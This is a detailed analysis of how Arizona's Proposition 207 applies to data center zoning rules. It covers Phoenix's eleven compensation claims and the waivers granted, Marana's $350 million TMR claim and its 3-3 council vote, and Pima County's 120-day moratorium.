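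Rules on fire risk and emergency access fit easily within the exemption, and noise rules fit fairly well. Rules to protect grid reliability are less certain to qualify. A blackout during a heat wave could kill people, and Phoenix now requires assurances from the utility that it can supply the power. But the utilities already decide how much power they can deliver to each site, so an owner could argue that the city's rule adds little protection.

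A court would also have to decide whether to judge the ordinance as a whole or one provision at a time. Sedona's ordinance had a single subject, whereas Phoenix's covers noise, power supply, distances and zoning districts. Most of these provisions probably cost owners little. The special permit requirement costs them the most, because it lets the council refuse the project.

If the court looks at the permit separately, the city will need to show that the permit protects health better than fixed standards would. Planning director Josh Bednarek explained that staff would evaluate each location earlier and make sure that health and safety concerns "are met". That reasoning has some merit, since a site beside a school raises different problems from one beside a freeway. But staff can already check fire lanes during site plan review, and they can enforce a decibel limit without a council vote.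 Owners will say that the permit mainly gives the council the power to refuse projects. The city's argument is stronger if the council can refuse a permit only for health and safety reasons.

Phoenix has also given reasons unrelated to health. Its planners wrote that data centers create few jobs, take up land that could go to employment and housing, and leave stretches of street "inactive", according to *Proposed zoning policy for Phoenix data centers needs 'crucial tweaks'*, an article on the website of Rose Law Group, a developers' law firm. These are sensible planning concerns, but in court they would have the same role as Sedona's small-town character. The owners' lawyers would quote them as the real purpose, and the city would have to show that the health concerns mattered more.

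Other cities now use similar language. Tucson's council asked in August 2025 for new data center zoning "in order to safeguard public health and safety", and told staff to study the rules in Phoenix and three other cities. Pima County also gave public health reasons for its temporary ban. The City of Mesa's *Ord 5957 Mesa City Code Data Centers* takes a more traditional approach, listing noise and heat beside "high-quality design", compatibility with nearby uses, and "general welfare", which the exemption does not include. An owner in Mesa could quote much of this language in a claim for payment.

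### Is the label a pretext?

Property rights advocates think cities use these labels to avoid paying. The Goldwater Institute, which says it drafted Proposition 207, accused Sedona of a "masquerade" in 2012. Bolick and Sandefur argued that owners would have no real protection if a city could exempt itself just by calling a rule a safety measure, since a council can describe nearly any rule that way. They didn't object to cities pursuing other goals, but wanted the public to pay for them instead of a few landowners.

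Phoenix's own conduct gives owners there some support. An owner might argue that if large data centers endangered the public, the city would not have allowed them for years and then exempted projects that already had site plan approval. The city can answer that changing the rules so late in a project is unfair, and that the fire code still applies to the exempted projects. Each site that Phoenix excuses from the special permit in its talks with owners also slightly weakens the claim that the permit is essential to safety, although a city may settle because it can't afford the compensation it would owe if it lost.

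Local governments reply that noise, air pollution and water supply are ordinary health matters, which cities regulated long before data centers existed. The wording of the exemption supports this argument because it includes both pollution control and sanitation. In 2009, Sparks urged Arizona governments to make full use of the exemptions for health, safety and nuisances, but expected that they would still have less freedom than before. On this view, mentioning the exemption is not a sign of bad faith, because the city is following the law that voters passed.

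That reply works well for a decibel limit or a rule on generator exhaust. It is much weaker for a rule about distance from transit or the look of a wall, because putting such rules in the same ordinance doesn't make them health measures. For the special permit, the result may depend on what the Phoenix council knew when it voted. Testimony from fire officials and sound engineers before the vote would help the city a good deal, and much more than a study it commissioned after the first claim arrived, since the council could not have relied on that study.

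## Phoenix: eleven claims and the city's waivers

The Phoenix city council unanimously adopted its data center rules, Ordinance G-7396, on July 2, 2025, despite what AZBEX called "dire warnings" from economic development officials. The ordinance defined data centers as a use in the zoning code and required a special permit for each new one.

### What the ordinance changed

Before the ordinance, the owner of suitably zoned land needed only site plan approval from city staff. Now the owner also needs a special permit, which the council votes on after a public hearing and a recommendation from the planning commission. The permit does not change the underlying zoning, but owners probably describe the new process as a rezoning because both require a council vote.

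The permit is available only in some districts. The City of Phoenix draft of May 1, 2025 listed two commercial districts, commerce parks and two industrial districts. It left out the neighborhood retail district, where Menlo's lawyers said the old interpretation had allowed data centers by right. Under the draft, a company's own server room would not need a permit if it took up no more than 10 percent of the site's floor area and the company didn't rent computing to others.

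The draft also required generators, transformers and other machinery to be at least 150 feet from streets and residential land, behind a building or a decorative wall. Each site needed a 30-foot landscaped strip around its edge, with two rows of shade trees. Such setbacks hurt small sites most. If a square parcel had streets or homes on all four sides, the 150-foot rule would leave only 3 acres for machinery on a 10-acre site, but about 45 acres on a 66-acre site.

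Before the vote, the council changed the draft to set noise limits in decibels. The earlier version had only stopped data centers near homes from raising the existing noise level by more than 5 percent. The council also added an exemption for projects that already had site plan approval. The city has treated preliminary approval as enough for the exemption, which was later disputed in Ahwatukee.

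Some in the industry sounded satisfied. Rose Law Group's website carried Ramos's report, *Phoenix adopts data center regulations*, and added a comment from Jordan Rose that the city had "found a way to balance stakeholder issues". By the following March, a lawyer at Rose's firm was representing Aligned Data Centers in a $75 million claim over the same ordinance. A city lawyer might want to quote the comment, but developers' lawyers have good reason to be polite about a council they will soon negotiate with.

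The council seems to have expected claims. The ordinance itself lets the council exempt an owner from the special permit "in its sole discretion" by granting a binding waiver under Proposition 207.

### The eleven demands

By late March 2026, eleven owners had written to the city asking for compensation or an exemption. AZBEX listed the sums:

| Owner | Demand | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dairy 51.8, LLC | $155.4 million | Open in March 2026 |
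| Property Reserve Arizona, LLC | $130.8 million | Open in March 2026 |
| Bill Sheely and the Sheely family | $112.8 million | Waiver, January 2026 |
| Scannell Properties #598, LLC | $75.5 million | Open in March 2026 |
| Aligned Data Centers | $75 million | Waiver, March 2026 |
| West Buckeye Rd LP | $54 million | Lawsuit |
| SI PHX02A, LLC | $53.6 million | Open in March 2026 |
| VP LB & 202, LLC | $44.6 million | Owner now plans housing |
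| Jeff Gordon and Envision Elliot, LLC | $23.3 million | Open in March 2026 |
| CMB III, LLC | $17.2 million | Open in March 2026 |
| LKY Real Estate Fund IV | $10 million | Waiver by March 2026 |

(Because of rounding, the sums add up to slightly less than AZBEX's total of nearly $753 million.)

These are the owners' figures, and no court has awarded any of them. An owner has little reason to ask for less than the highest defensible amount, since the demand is also an opening offer and an owner who loses in court doesn't have to pay the city's legal fees. Any payment would come from the general fund, which pays for police, firefighters, parks and libraries. The fund has recently been around $2 billion a year, so paying every claim in full would take roughly a third of one year's total.

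The city is unlikely to owe anything close to that. One check is to divide a claim by the acreage. The two Avondale sales suggested that data center land might be worth about $725,000 an acre more than ordinary industrial land. West Buckeye's claim comes to about $770,000 an acre. VP LB & 202 appears to be the developer Vintage Partners, which owns 63 acres at Lower Buckeye Road and Loop 202. Its claim comes to about $710,000 an acre. Both figures are in a range that buyers have paid, though two sales can't prove that either is right.

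Dairy 51.8's claim is much higher, at about $2.35 million in lost value for each of its 66 acres. That is roughly twice the full price per acre that QTS paid in Avondale. The demand equals exactly $3 million for each of 51.8 acres, the number in the company's name, so the owner may have started from a round figure per acre. Dairy 51.8's progress toward a power connection could justify a high price, but the company would need strong evidence to support one this high.

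The eleven claims added together may also overstate the owners' losses. Each owner values the land as if a data center company would buy it, but the utilities around Phoenix have little power to spare and might not be able to serve all eleven sites. An appraiser could reasonably conclude that some of the sites would never have become data centers, even under the old rules.

### Waivers instead of payments

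Phoenix has so far resolved claims by exempting the owners. On January 21, 2026, after the three postponements, the council granted the Sheely family its waiver, according to tldrgov's *City Council Formal Meeting* (2026), a copy of the council's records. Before the vote, the council specified that the waiver neither approved nor denied power generation on the site, and that the applicant accepted the need for a separate review of it. By late March, the city had also granted a waiver to LKY, the owner with the smallest claim.

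Aligned wanted to turn a vacant office park in Deer Valley, in the north of the city, into a data center campus, ABC15 reported. It demanded $75,435,397 from the city on October 13, 2025, and could have sued after 90 days. The council approved a waiver on March 25, 2026, more than five months after the demand, according to the City of Phoenix's *City Council Formal Meeting Results* (2026).

Under the draft waiver in the City of Phoenix's *City Council Formal Meeting Agenda* (2026), Aligned would not need the special permit if it accepted several pages of conditions. The council revised the waiver on the day of the vote, so some final terms may differ.

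Many of the conditions concern fire. Aligned must plan access roads with the fire department, give it building layouts, train with emergency crews, and host tours before the buildings open. It must also tell the city where it keeps hazardous materials and take steps against battery fires, which can spread from cell to cell and give off dangerous gases.

The noise limit is 55 decibels by day and 45 between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., measured at the nearest residential property line. A refrigerator is about as loud as 45 decibels. If a new noise study supports it, the limit can rise up to the existing background noise level, which would matter on a site so close to two freeways.

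The limits on power may affect Aligned's business more. Before final site plan approval, the company must show the city a final agreement with the utility APS to supply the campus. It can't generate its own power except with backup generators, which may run only during outages and for testing and maintenance. It also can't seek new transmission lines to bring in power from outside the immediate vicinity. Together these conditions limit the size of the campus to what the power already nearby can support. The draft also permanently bans nuclear power on the site.

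Aligned would have had to keep some of these promises anyway. The fire code applies to every building in Phoenix. The water conditions mostly repeat the city's 2024 ordinance on large users, which requires a development using 250,000 gallons a day to have a conservation plan, and one using 500,000 gallons to show that it will reuse at least 30 percent of its water. The city gained more from the limits on generators and transmission lines, which it might have struggled to impose on a by-right project.

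The draft also requires Aligned to maintain an independent cybersecurity certification and name a qualified security officer. These requirements have no obvious connection to the neighbors' health. If the city had put them in an ordinance, owners could have cited them as evidence that it had a purpose other than protecting health. The city doesn't have to defend them in a negotiated waiver, because Aligned agreed to them.

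In the draft's opening background statements, Aligned and the city also acknowledge that the "primary purpose" of the special permit is to protect public health and safety. That is very close to what Phoenix would have to prove to win the exemption against another owner. Aligned's signature wouldn't bind anyone else, and a judge would probably give little weight to a statement that a company signed to get its project approved, but the city gave up nothing to get it.

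The waiver bars any future claim by Aligned over the ordinance. Both the waiver and the conditions pass to later owners and tenants. The draft sets no specific penalty for breaking the conditions, but it makes the exemption "subject to" them. The city could therefore argue that an owner who breaks a condition needs a special permit and has no right to compensation for that requirement. An owner would presumably answer that the city can't withdraw the exemption and still enforce the waiver.

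Residents have less say in a waiver than in a special permit, even when the waiver contains nearly every safeguard the council wanted. The city promised to publish the terms of Aligned's waiver 24 hours before the council meeting, and said they could still change after that. Under the ordinance, a special permit would have brought the project before the planning commission as well as the council, and given neighbors more time to read the plans and object.

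Phoenix could also reasonably say that a waiver with conditions is better than the alternatives. If the city refused a waiver and lost in court, it would have to pay compensation. Repealing the ordinance would remove the special permit requirement for everyone, including later buyers, most of whom can't claim under Proposition 207.

On July 1, 2026, the council took up several more requests to waive the special permit, and people raised concerns about noise and the effects on neighborhoods, according to Govly's *Phoenix City Council Formal Meeting July 1, 2026* (2026). Some claims that were open in March may therefore have ended. As of early December 2026, the city does not appear to have paid any of the eleven owners or formally refused any of them a waiver.

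### Homes instead of a data center

Vintage Partners bought its land from the state transportation department and began planning a data center there. Late in 2025, after the new rules, it sought compensation under Proposition 207. The city instead asked it to drop the claim and redevelop the land for something else, according to Hoodline's *Scottsdale Builder Yanks Plug on Laveen Data Hub* (2026), which relied on the Phoenix Business Journal.

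Vintage agreed to change its plans after talks with the council and staff. It has now asked for a rezoning that would allow 1,000 homes and 22 acres of shops, restaurants and other businesses, Murphy reported. In its application, the company mentioned the "substantial financial impacts" of the change.

The city could also settle a claim by rezoning the land for other uses. If the land would be worth $44.6 million less without a data center, a rezoning for apartments and shops might recover part of that loss, at no direct cost to the general fund. The city would also get housing, which its planners had said they preferred to data centers on such land. But this only works where people want to live and the owner is willing to build homes, so it would be less useful to the owner of an industrial site beside a rail yard. The council also has to be careful about what it promises, since it must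 still hold a public hearing on the rezoning and consider any objections.

AZBEX still listed Vintage's $44.6 million claim in late March. Vintage has some reason not to drop the claim until the council approves the homes, because it would have neither project if the rezoning failed.

### The West Buckeye lawsuit

West Buckeye Rd LP is the only one of the eleven owners that AZBEX reported had sued. It owns 70 acres at Buckeye Road and 99th Avenue, on the west side of the city. According to its complaint in Maricopa County Superior Court, the city told the company in October 2025 that it was willing to negotiate. The company sent more details in November to help the city evaluate the claim, but received neither money nor a waiver. It is asking the court to order the city to compensate it for the lost value and pay its legal fees.

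Besides the loss of more than $54 million in market value, the company estimates that it would have to spend at least $9 million to meet the new standards. It would spend the $9 million only if it got a special permit, in which case it would keep at least some of the extra value of data center land.

The true loss is probably between $9 million and $54 million. Suppose $54 million is the whole extra value of a data center site. With an even chance of approval, the expected loss is half of $54 million plus half of $9 million, or $31.5 million. With an 80 percent chance of approval, the expected loss is $18 million.

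The owner could reply that the extra value was originally more than $54 million, and that the claim already allows for some chance of approval. But if that chance was even, the land would have had to be worth $99 million more as a data center site, or about $1.4 million an acre. That extra value alone is more than the full price per acre that QTS paid for its land in Avondale. So West Buckeye's figure looks reasonable if the company had almost no chance of getting a permit, and high if it had a fair chance.

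West Buckeye must first show that the old informal interpretation gave it an existing right, and the city can argue that the health and safety exemption applies. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The city could still offer a waiver, as it did for Aligned after the 90 days had passed, and the case could end without a decision on either question. Other owners can wait for the outcome, since they have until the summer of 2028 to sue.

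### The neighbors' claim

Phoenix also faces a claim from residents who think it has been too generous to a developer. On November 20, 2026, the Ahwatukee Community Alliance filed notice of an $11 million claim over a 38-acre data center campus near 48th Street and Thistle Landing Drive. The developer is Menlo Digital, the data center arm of Menlo Equities. Webb reported that the residents accuse the city of "backroom deals".

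The residents argue that the project no longer qualified for the exemption from the 2025 rules. Phoenix gave it preliminary approval in 2024, which officials say exempts it from the new ordinance. The residents' attorney, Anthony Ramirez, says the preliminary site plan expired on May 6, 2026, and the city approved the final plan only later that month, according to Focal News' *Ahwatukee Residents File $11M Claim to Halt 1M-Square-Foot Data Center* (2026). Menlo's lawyers had earlier given the expiry date as May 10. The difference matters only if the city approved the final plan between those two dates.

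The more important question is whether the exemption outlasts the approval. If having approval on July 2, 2025 exempted a project for good, a later lapse might not matter. If not, Menlo may have needed a special permit from the day its plan expired. The city could answer that Menlo had applied for final approval in time and shouldn't lose its rights because staff took a few extra weeks, assuming that is what happened.

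The residents want $10 million for nuisance, $1 million for lost property value, and a court order to stop construction. In law, a nuisance is a use of land that unreasonably interferes with other people's enjoyment of theirs. Their claim does not depend on Proposition 207, since the city has not restricted the residents' own property. Their filing is a notice of claim, which Arizona requires before almost any suit for damages against a public body. If the city doesn't respond within 60 days, the law treats the claim as denied, so the residents could sue from about January 19, 2027.

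The claim for damages looks difficult. Menlo is building the data center, so a nuisance suit would more naturally be against Menlo than the city. Arizona law also generally protects public bodies from paying damages over permits they have issued, unless an employee was grossly negligent or meant to cause harm. The campus isn't running yet, so the residents can't measure the noise of its cooling equipment, though they may have evidence about the construction.

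The residents' request to stop the work seems stronger, because it depends mainly on whether the city followed its own ordinance. They would not have to prove how much value their houses had lost. They would probably have to show that the project harms them in a way it doesn't harm the general public, which should be easier for people who live next to it.

A win for the residents could lead to another claim under Proposition 207. If a court decided that Menlo needed a special permit, Menlo could demand compensation for losing the right to build without one. At West Buckeye's figure of $770,000 an acre, a claim for 38 acres would come to about $29 million, not counting anything Menlo has already built. The city would have to pay, fight the claim in court, or grant Menlo a waiver and let the project go ahead.

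## Marana: a $350 million claim and a proposed deal

Marana, a town northwest of Tucson, wrote its rules for data centers before any developer had applied to build one. A landowner who says the rules lowered the value of its land is still claiming $350 million from the town, more than twice the largest demand against Phoenix. On December 1, 2026, the town council split 3-3 on a deal that would end the claim by letting the owner build a data center without a rezoning. The council plans to consider the deal again on December 15.

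### The rules of December 2024

Marana worked on its data center rules for most of a year. Town of Marana's *Town Clarifies Data Center Review Process and Development Standards* (2026) lists a council retreat in February 2024, a study session in May, 45 days of public comment, and hearings before the planning commission and the council. Town of Marana's *Marana Ordinance No. 2024.029* (2024) then added data centers to the zoning code and prohibited them as a main use in every standard district. A business in an industrial district may still run its own data center if the facility takes up no more than 15 percent of the site and doesn't serve outside customers.

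Anyone else needs a specific plan, which is a custom set of zoning rules for one area. The council adopts or amends these plans through the rezoning process, so it can refuse. An older plan that allows industry isn't enough, because the ordinance requires one "explicitly created or amended for the purpose of data center development".

The ordinance also sets standards for the data centers the council approves. Buildings and machinery must be at least 400 feet from land planned or zoned for homes, and noise at the edge of that land can't exceed 55 decibels. The town won't supply drinking water for cooling. Appearance standards require, for example, neutral colors and at least five architectural features from a list that includes canopies and arcades. During a rezoning, the council can waive any of these standards or add stricter ones that are reasonably related to the project's impact.

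On October 20, 2026, the council voted 5-1 to tighten the rules. According to Tucson Daily Brief's *Marana tightens data center noise rules and adds decommissioning bonds* (2026), the council lowered the nighttime noise limit near homes to 50 decibels and added limits on low-frequency rumble, which the usual decibel scale understates. Developers must also post a financial guarantee to cover the cost of dismantling an abandoned site. Council Member Patrick Cavanaugh cast the only vote against the changes because he thought they were too weak and worried that operators would treat fines as a cost of doing business.

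### The demand of July 30

TMR Investors LLC is the majority owner and developer of the Tortolita Specific Plan area, roughly 1,780 acres east of Interstate 10, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Marana council ties 3-3 on letting a developer skip data center rezoning* (2026). Marana adopted the plan in 2007, amended it in 2017 and authorized a development agreement. The town's *Marana Ordinance No. 2018.021* (2018) shows that TMR was already involved by then. The company should therefore have little trouble proving that it acquired most of its land before the data center rules. But its plan has no provision that would satisfy the new requirement for a plan made expressly for data centers, so TMR would need a rezoning to build a data center.

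TMR demanded $350 million on July 30, 2026, well within the three-year limit. The town's 90 days to respond ended on October 28, and TMR has been free to sue since then.

News outlets disagree about whether the landowner has sued. Cree wrote in the Arizona Daily Star article *Marana council delays vote on data center zoning exception* that the landowner had sued. The Tucson Daily Brief and AZPM called the matter a claim. So did the Tucson Daily Brief's *Marana Town Council* (2026), an AI-written preview of the December 1 meeting based on the town's agenda.

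"Claim" is probably a more accurate word than "lawsuit." The only filing with a reported date is the July 30 demand, and TMR couldn't have sued over the rules that day because the 90-day waiting period had only begun. No court or case number has appeared in the coverage. As of early December 2026, TMR does not appear to have sued, though it could at any time if the deal fails.

### Could TMR have built a data center before?

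Council Member Jackie McGuire called TMR's claim weak. The claim's strength depends mostly on what the company could build before the ordinance took effect in January 2025. The Tortolita plan allows up to 93.17 acres of industrial land. If its list of industrial uses covered a data center, TMR lost an existing right when the town began to require a rezoning. Otherwise, TMR would have to argue that data centers counted as a similar use.

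Phoenix owners make that argument too, but they have a letter from the city confirming that data centers were permitted. No such letter is known in Marana. On its *Data Centers* web page, the Town of Marana says the 2024 ordinance "clarified" the approval requirements, so it may argue that the ordinance took away no existing rights.

That argument is harder to make because the ordinance bars data centers from certain older zoning districts "notwithstanding any language" in the code that permits commercial and industrial uses there. The town's lawyers probably included those words because they thought the existing language might allow data centers. TMR's land is under a specific plan and not in one of those districts, but a judge could reasonably conclude that the existing rules for industrial land elsewhere in town might allow them too. The 2017 development agreement might also help TMR,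 since such agreements often promise an owner that the rules for a project will stay the same for some years.

Marana would also have trouble with the health and safety exemption. Its ordinance describes the site standards as meant to reduce the "physical, environmental, and visual impacts" of data centers, and the building standards as meant to make them "more visually appealing and welcoming". The limits on noise and generators do protect health, but TMR's loss comes mainly from the rezoning requirement, and the town would have to prove that it adopted that requirement chiefly for health and safety. So the town's best defense is probably that TMR never had the right, and the wording of the Tortolita plan will matter more than anything council members have said about the claim.

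### Is $350 million plausible?

McGuire also said the sum was "not anywhere close to the things that we've seen in Phoenix". The figures support this, since the demand is nearly half the total of all eleven Phoenix demands.

TMR has not publicly said how many acres its $350 million claim covers. If it covers only the 93.17 acres of industrial land, the lost value is about $3.8 million an acre. That is about five times West Buckeye's figure in Phoenix and three times the full price per acre that QTS paid for its site in Avondale. If the claim covers all 1,780 acres, the loss is about $197,000 an acre, well within what data center land can sell for.

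The smaller base is the right one unless TMR can show that the plan allowed data centers outside the industrial land. An owner can't lose a right it never had, and it would be strange if the plan had allowed a data center on land meant for houses. TMR might say that a data center would have made the rest of its land more valuable by paying for roads and power lines, but a data center could equally have made the nearby lots harder to sell.

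A rough estimate for 93.17 acres is much lower. The Avondale sales suggest a premium of $725,000 an acre, at which a complete ban would have cost TMR about $68 million. But Marana didn't ban data centers, and TMR could still apply for a rezoning. Its loss would be about $34 million if it had an even chance of winning one, or about $14 million if it had an 80 percent chance, plus the cost of applying in either case.

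The town has some evidence that the chance of approval was good. In January 2026, the council approved the first data center rezonings to come before it, on about 600 acres near Luckett Road, with no votes against. An appraiser has to value TMR's land as of December 2024, before anyone knew how the council would vote, but the approvals still suggest that the new process did not amount to a ban.

Prices near Avondale may also be too high for land north of Tucson. Pima County sold the site for Project Blue, a large data center planned outside Tucson, for just over $27 million in December 2025, AZ Luminaria reported. TMR is asking for about thirteen times that. The county wanted the project, so it may have accepted less than a private seller would. Even so, a court that ruled for TMR would be much more likely to award tens of millions of dollars than hundreds of millions.

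### What the agreement would do

The proposed waiver would stop Marana from enforcing two sections of its code on up to 93.17 acres, all in the Pinal County part of the property. Town Attorney Jane Fairall told the council that the main effect would be to remove the rezoning requirement. A data center there would go through design review by town staff instead.

The agreement would restore most of the other rules as contract terms. TMR would have to follow the town's requirements on water, power, noise, and building and site design, and the October rules on noise and dismantling would apply in full. But the town would enforce contract terms differently from ordinances. It can cite or fine someone who breaks an ordinance, or act against their business license, but it usually has to go to court over a broken contract unless the contract provides for penalties.

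In return, TMR would drop the $350 million claim and give up the right to sue over the data center rules again. It would also pay $4 million toward public projects and give about 15 acres to a veterans' cemetery. TMR would owe both before the first building permit for a data center, so the town would get neither if nobody built one. At $725,000 an acre, the $4 million would be about 6 percent of the waiver's likely value, which is what the right to build a data center adds to the land.

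Water was the most disputed part. Because the town won't supply drinking water for cooling, the builder would need another source, and staff said that a well on the property could provide it. The builder would have to show that there was enough water, and staff expected the town to hire its own hydrologist to check. But the agreement sets no limit on how much groundwater the data center could pump. The operator would report its pumping to the state each year and then choose how to offset it:

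- supply the town with renewable water equal to five times what it pumped, with a minimum of 25 acre-feet;
- give the town credits for an equal amount of water already stored underground; or
- pay $600 per acre-foot, a fee that would rise each year up to the regional rate for replenishing groundwater.

An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, enough to cover an acre a foot deep. A data center that pumped 100 million gallons a year would use about 307 acre-feet and could settle its obligation for roughly $184,000. That is a minor expense for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a campus, so the company has little reason to use less water. The first option would require more than 1,500 acre-feet of renewable water for the same pumping, so an operator would probably choose that option only if it had a very cheap supply.

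The fee isn't obviously too low as a price for water. At the same meeting, the council agreed to spend just under $5 million to store up to 6,200 acre-feet of Colorado River water a year for two years. If that covers the full amount for both years, the price is about $400 an acre-foot. But McGuire said, "I don't think people out in that area can drink dollars," and water stored or bought elsewhere does not refill a neighbor's well.

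A cap on pumping would deal with this more directly. The town could also require the operator to monitor nearby wells and deepen any that its pumping dried up.

### The tied vote

Council Member John Officer moved to approve the deal with an added requirement that the developer follow any future changes to the data center rules. Fairall had explained that the terms would stay fixed for those 93.17 acres unless someone amended the agreement. Staff had not yet discussed the added requirement with TMR.

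Officer, Vice Mayor Roxanne Ziegler and Mayor Jon Post voted yes. Less of their reasoning has been reported, but the deal would have removed the risk of a large judgment while keeping most of the town's standards. Post has also supported data centers before, saying at the January hearing on the Luckett Road sites that Marana "cannot be the community that ignores opportunities".

McGuire, Cavanaugh and Council Member Teri Murphy voted no. McGuire wanted two more weeks to work out how the town would apply and enforce Officer's addition, and pointed out that land outside the town's control borders the property on three sides. "We only get one shot," McGuire said of such agreements. Cavanaugh said wells in the area are fragile and many people who depend on them have low incomes. He had voted for the Luckett Road rezonings in January after saying he would need "a lot of trust" in the developer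 and the power companies, but by October he regretted that vote.

Council Member Herb Kai did not vote, which made a tie possible. The council then agreed by voice vote to bring the matter back on December 15. The tie does not reliably predict the result of any final vote, because at least some of the members who voted no wanted better terms or more time, and might accept a waiver that limited pumping.

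TMR may find Officer's addition hard to accept. If the developer had to follow every future rule, the council could approve the waiver in December and ban data centers in January, after TMR had given up its claim. A narrower version could work if it held the developer to later rules on matters such as noise, fire and water that applied to every data center in town, but not to a ban or a new rezoning requirement. TMR would still want some protection against a noise limit so low that no data center could meet it.

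### What Marana would give up

First, residents would lose public hearings like those held for the Luckett Road project. The owners applied in October 2025, and the developer, Beale Infrastructure, held a neighborhood meeting on November 19. The planning commission held a public meeting on December 10, and the council voted on January 6 after hours of comments from a packed room. By then residents knew that the campus would need 550 to 750 megawatts and which utilities would supply it. They did not stop the project, but they could question the developer about a specific proposal.

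The council would be agreeing to a data center on TMR's land before seeing a proposal for one. A resident who spoke on December 1 asked for limits on megawatts, floor area and pumping, a deadline for TMR to build, and a public hearing before any change to the agreement. The draft has no end date, so a company could use the waiver in 2040 for a kind of data center nobody has designed yet. These requests seem reasonable, since a deadline and a size limit would be a small burden on TMR if it has a real project in mind.

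Residents might also lose the chance to put the decision on the ballot. Opponents of the Luckett Road rezonings gathered about twice the 1,360 signatures they needed to challenge each one, according to KGUN 9, a Tucson television station. The town rejected the petitions, saying they lacked a legal description of the land, and a court later sided with the town.

It isn't clear that opponents could petition against a waiver. Arizona voters can challenge decisions that set policy by referendum, but not ones that carry out existing policy. Chamber Business News' *Court rejects referenda challenges tied to Marana development projects* reported that, in a dispute over Marana's downtown, the court put a resolution in the second group because it carried out a plan from 2008. The court also rejected the argument that every development agreement must be open to a referendum. TMR could argue that its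 waiver carries out the Tortolita plan. Opponents could fairly answer that exempting 93 acres from a 2024 ordinance is a new policy.

The council might also lose the power to change the rules. This has already happened at Luckett Road, even without a waiver. The January plans copied the noise limits of the time, so the nighttime limit there will stay at 55 decibels. In nine months the council learned more about data center noise and lowered the limit to 50 for other sites, but it could not apply the new limit to the two projects it had already approved. A sound of 55 decibels carries about three times as much energy as one of 50. TMR's agreement would be even harder to correct if it lasted for decades.

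Finally, a generous settlement could attract more claims. Other owners of industrial land in Marana have until about the fall of 2027 to send a demand. If TMR wins an exemption at little cost by claiming an implausible sum, they will have good reason to try the same thing. At least one other developer is going through the ordinary process, for a site called Ranch House, and might then see less reason to do so.

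### The risk of refusing

The council has to weigh all this against what a court might order. A $350 million judgment would be a disaster for Marana. It would be more than three and a half times the up to $96 million in bonds that the council authorized in October to double the capacity of its sewage treatment plant. Town Manager Terry Rozema said at the January hearing that Marana already needed a great deal of infrastructure "that we do not have the money to do".

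A more realistic award of $34 million would be about a third the size of the sewer bonds, but harder to pay for. The town expects fees from new development to cover the sewer debt, but it can't charge developers for a lost lawsuit, so the money would have to come from taxes or cuts to other services. The judge could also order the town to pay TMR's legal fees.

If the town has a one in three chance of losing $34 million, its expected cost is about $11 million, plus its own legal fees. A large city could accept that risk and fight, especially if winning would discourage other claims. A small town might sensibly pay something to avoid the risk, much as a family insures its house. The waiver costs the town no money, and a data center would bring in tax revenue, so granting it is tempting even if the claim is weak. The neighbors would bear most of the harm, through the effect on their wells and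 the loss of their chance to object.

The council could reject this draft and still avoid a trial, because TMR also has reasons to settle. A suit could take years, and TMR might lose on the first question, whether it ever had the right to build a data center. Before voting again, the council could ask TMR for its appraisal and for the part of the Tortolita plan that it relies on. If the plan clearly allowed data centers, the town should probably take the deal with a pumping cap and a deadline. If it didn't, the town's position is much stronger than it looks from the size of the demand, and the town could reasonably insist on a rezoning.

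## Temporary bans: Pima County's pause and the proposed statewide one

In September 2026, Pima County adopted a 120-day moratorium on new data centers, and Democratic leaders may propose a longer one for the whole state. Phoenix and Marana changed their zoning rules permanently. A temporary halt should cost owners less than a permanent rule, because they can still build when it ends. But Proposition 207 has no exemption for temporary rules, so owners could still file claims over a moratorium.

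### Does a pause reduce an existing right?

An owner can point to the Act's text, which covers any reduction in the right to use land and sets no minimum duration. Someone who could get a permit for a data center last week and can't get one today has lost a use of the land, at least for now.

The government can answer that the owner still has the right to build and only has to wait, as every developer does for permits. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about federal takings in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). It held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, partly because land recovers its value when a halt ends. The government's argument is weaker under Proposition 207, which makes it pay for much smaller losses than federal law does.

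The Flagstaff and Sedona rulings concerned permanent ordinances, so they don't settle the matter, but the Act's timetable gives some guidance. An owner has to send a demand and wait 90 days, and can sue only if the law still applies to the parcel then. Read literally, this means a pause of less than 90 days could end before anyone could sue over it. If the pause lasts 120 days, an owner who sends a demand on the first day can sue with about 30 days left. An owner who waits more than a month to send one is too late because the pause will end before the 90 days do, even though the Act normally allows three years.

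A court could read the text differently. It might dismiss even a timely suit once the pause ended, reasoning that the government had in effect repealed the law. Or it might let the owner collect for the lost months, because the Act measures the loss on the date of enactment. A government that adopted consecutive 89-day pauses would also take a risk, because a judge could treat them as a single law.

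### What a delay costs

The loss from a short pause is probably small. Take the parcel worth $40 million to a data center company and $25 million to anyone else. Suppose buyers expect a return of 10 percent a year, and that without the pause a company would have started building right away. The land is then worth less for each month the company has to wait:

| Length of the pause | Value of the land | Owner's loss |
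|---|---|---|
| 120 days | $38.8 million | $1.2 million |
| 1 year | $36.4 million | $3.6 million |
| 3 years | $30.1 million | $9.9 million |
| 5 years | $25 million | $15 million |

A five-year pause costs the owner as much as a ban, because the owner would make more by selling the land for warehouses than by waiting. Many owners would lose less than the amounts in the table. A company that needs two years to get a power connection loses nothing from a 120-day halt if it can keep working on the connection during the halt.

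The loss could also be larger, because buyers will consider whether a permanent ban might follow the pause. If they see a one in five chance that the county will permanently ban data centers after the 120 days, the land is worth only about $36 million, and most of the $4 million loss comes from the expected ban. The county would argue that it can't owe money for a law it hasn't passed, and that the owner can make a claim if it passes the ban. That seems right, since otherwise an owner might collect twice for the same loss. But an appraiser may find it hard to separate the pause's effect on the price from the effect of the expected ban.

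### Pima County's 120 days

Pima County's Board of Supervisors zones the land outside Tucson, Marana and the area's other cities and towns. In August 2026, after meeting privately with the county's attorneys, the board voted 3-2 to have staff draft a 120-day moratorium. Supervisors Rex Scott and Steve Christy voted no. Scott attributed his vote to legal advice that he was not free to disclose, AZ Luminaria reported.

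The board adopted the moratorium on September 22 by the same margin, with Jennifer Allen, Andrés Cano and Matt Heinz in favor. By then it was much weaker. *A moratorium for no one* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that the supervisors held an unscheduled, hour-long private session just before the public discussion and came back with an exemption for Project Blue and Project Gravel, the only data centers the county said it was discussing with developers. Ferguson guessed that someone had threatened to sue, which several supervisors would neither confirm nor deny. Scott supported the exemption and opposed the moratorium, citing legal advice for both votes.

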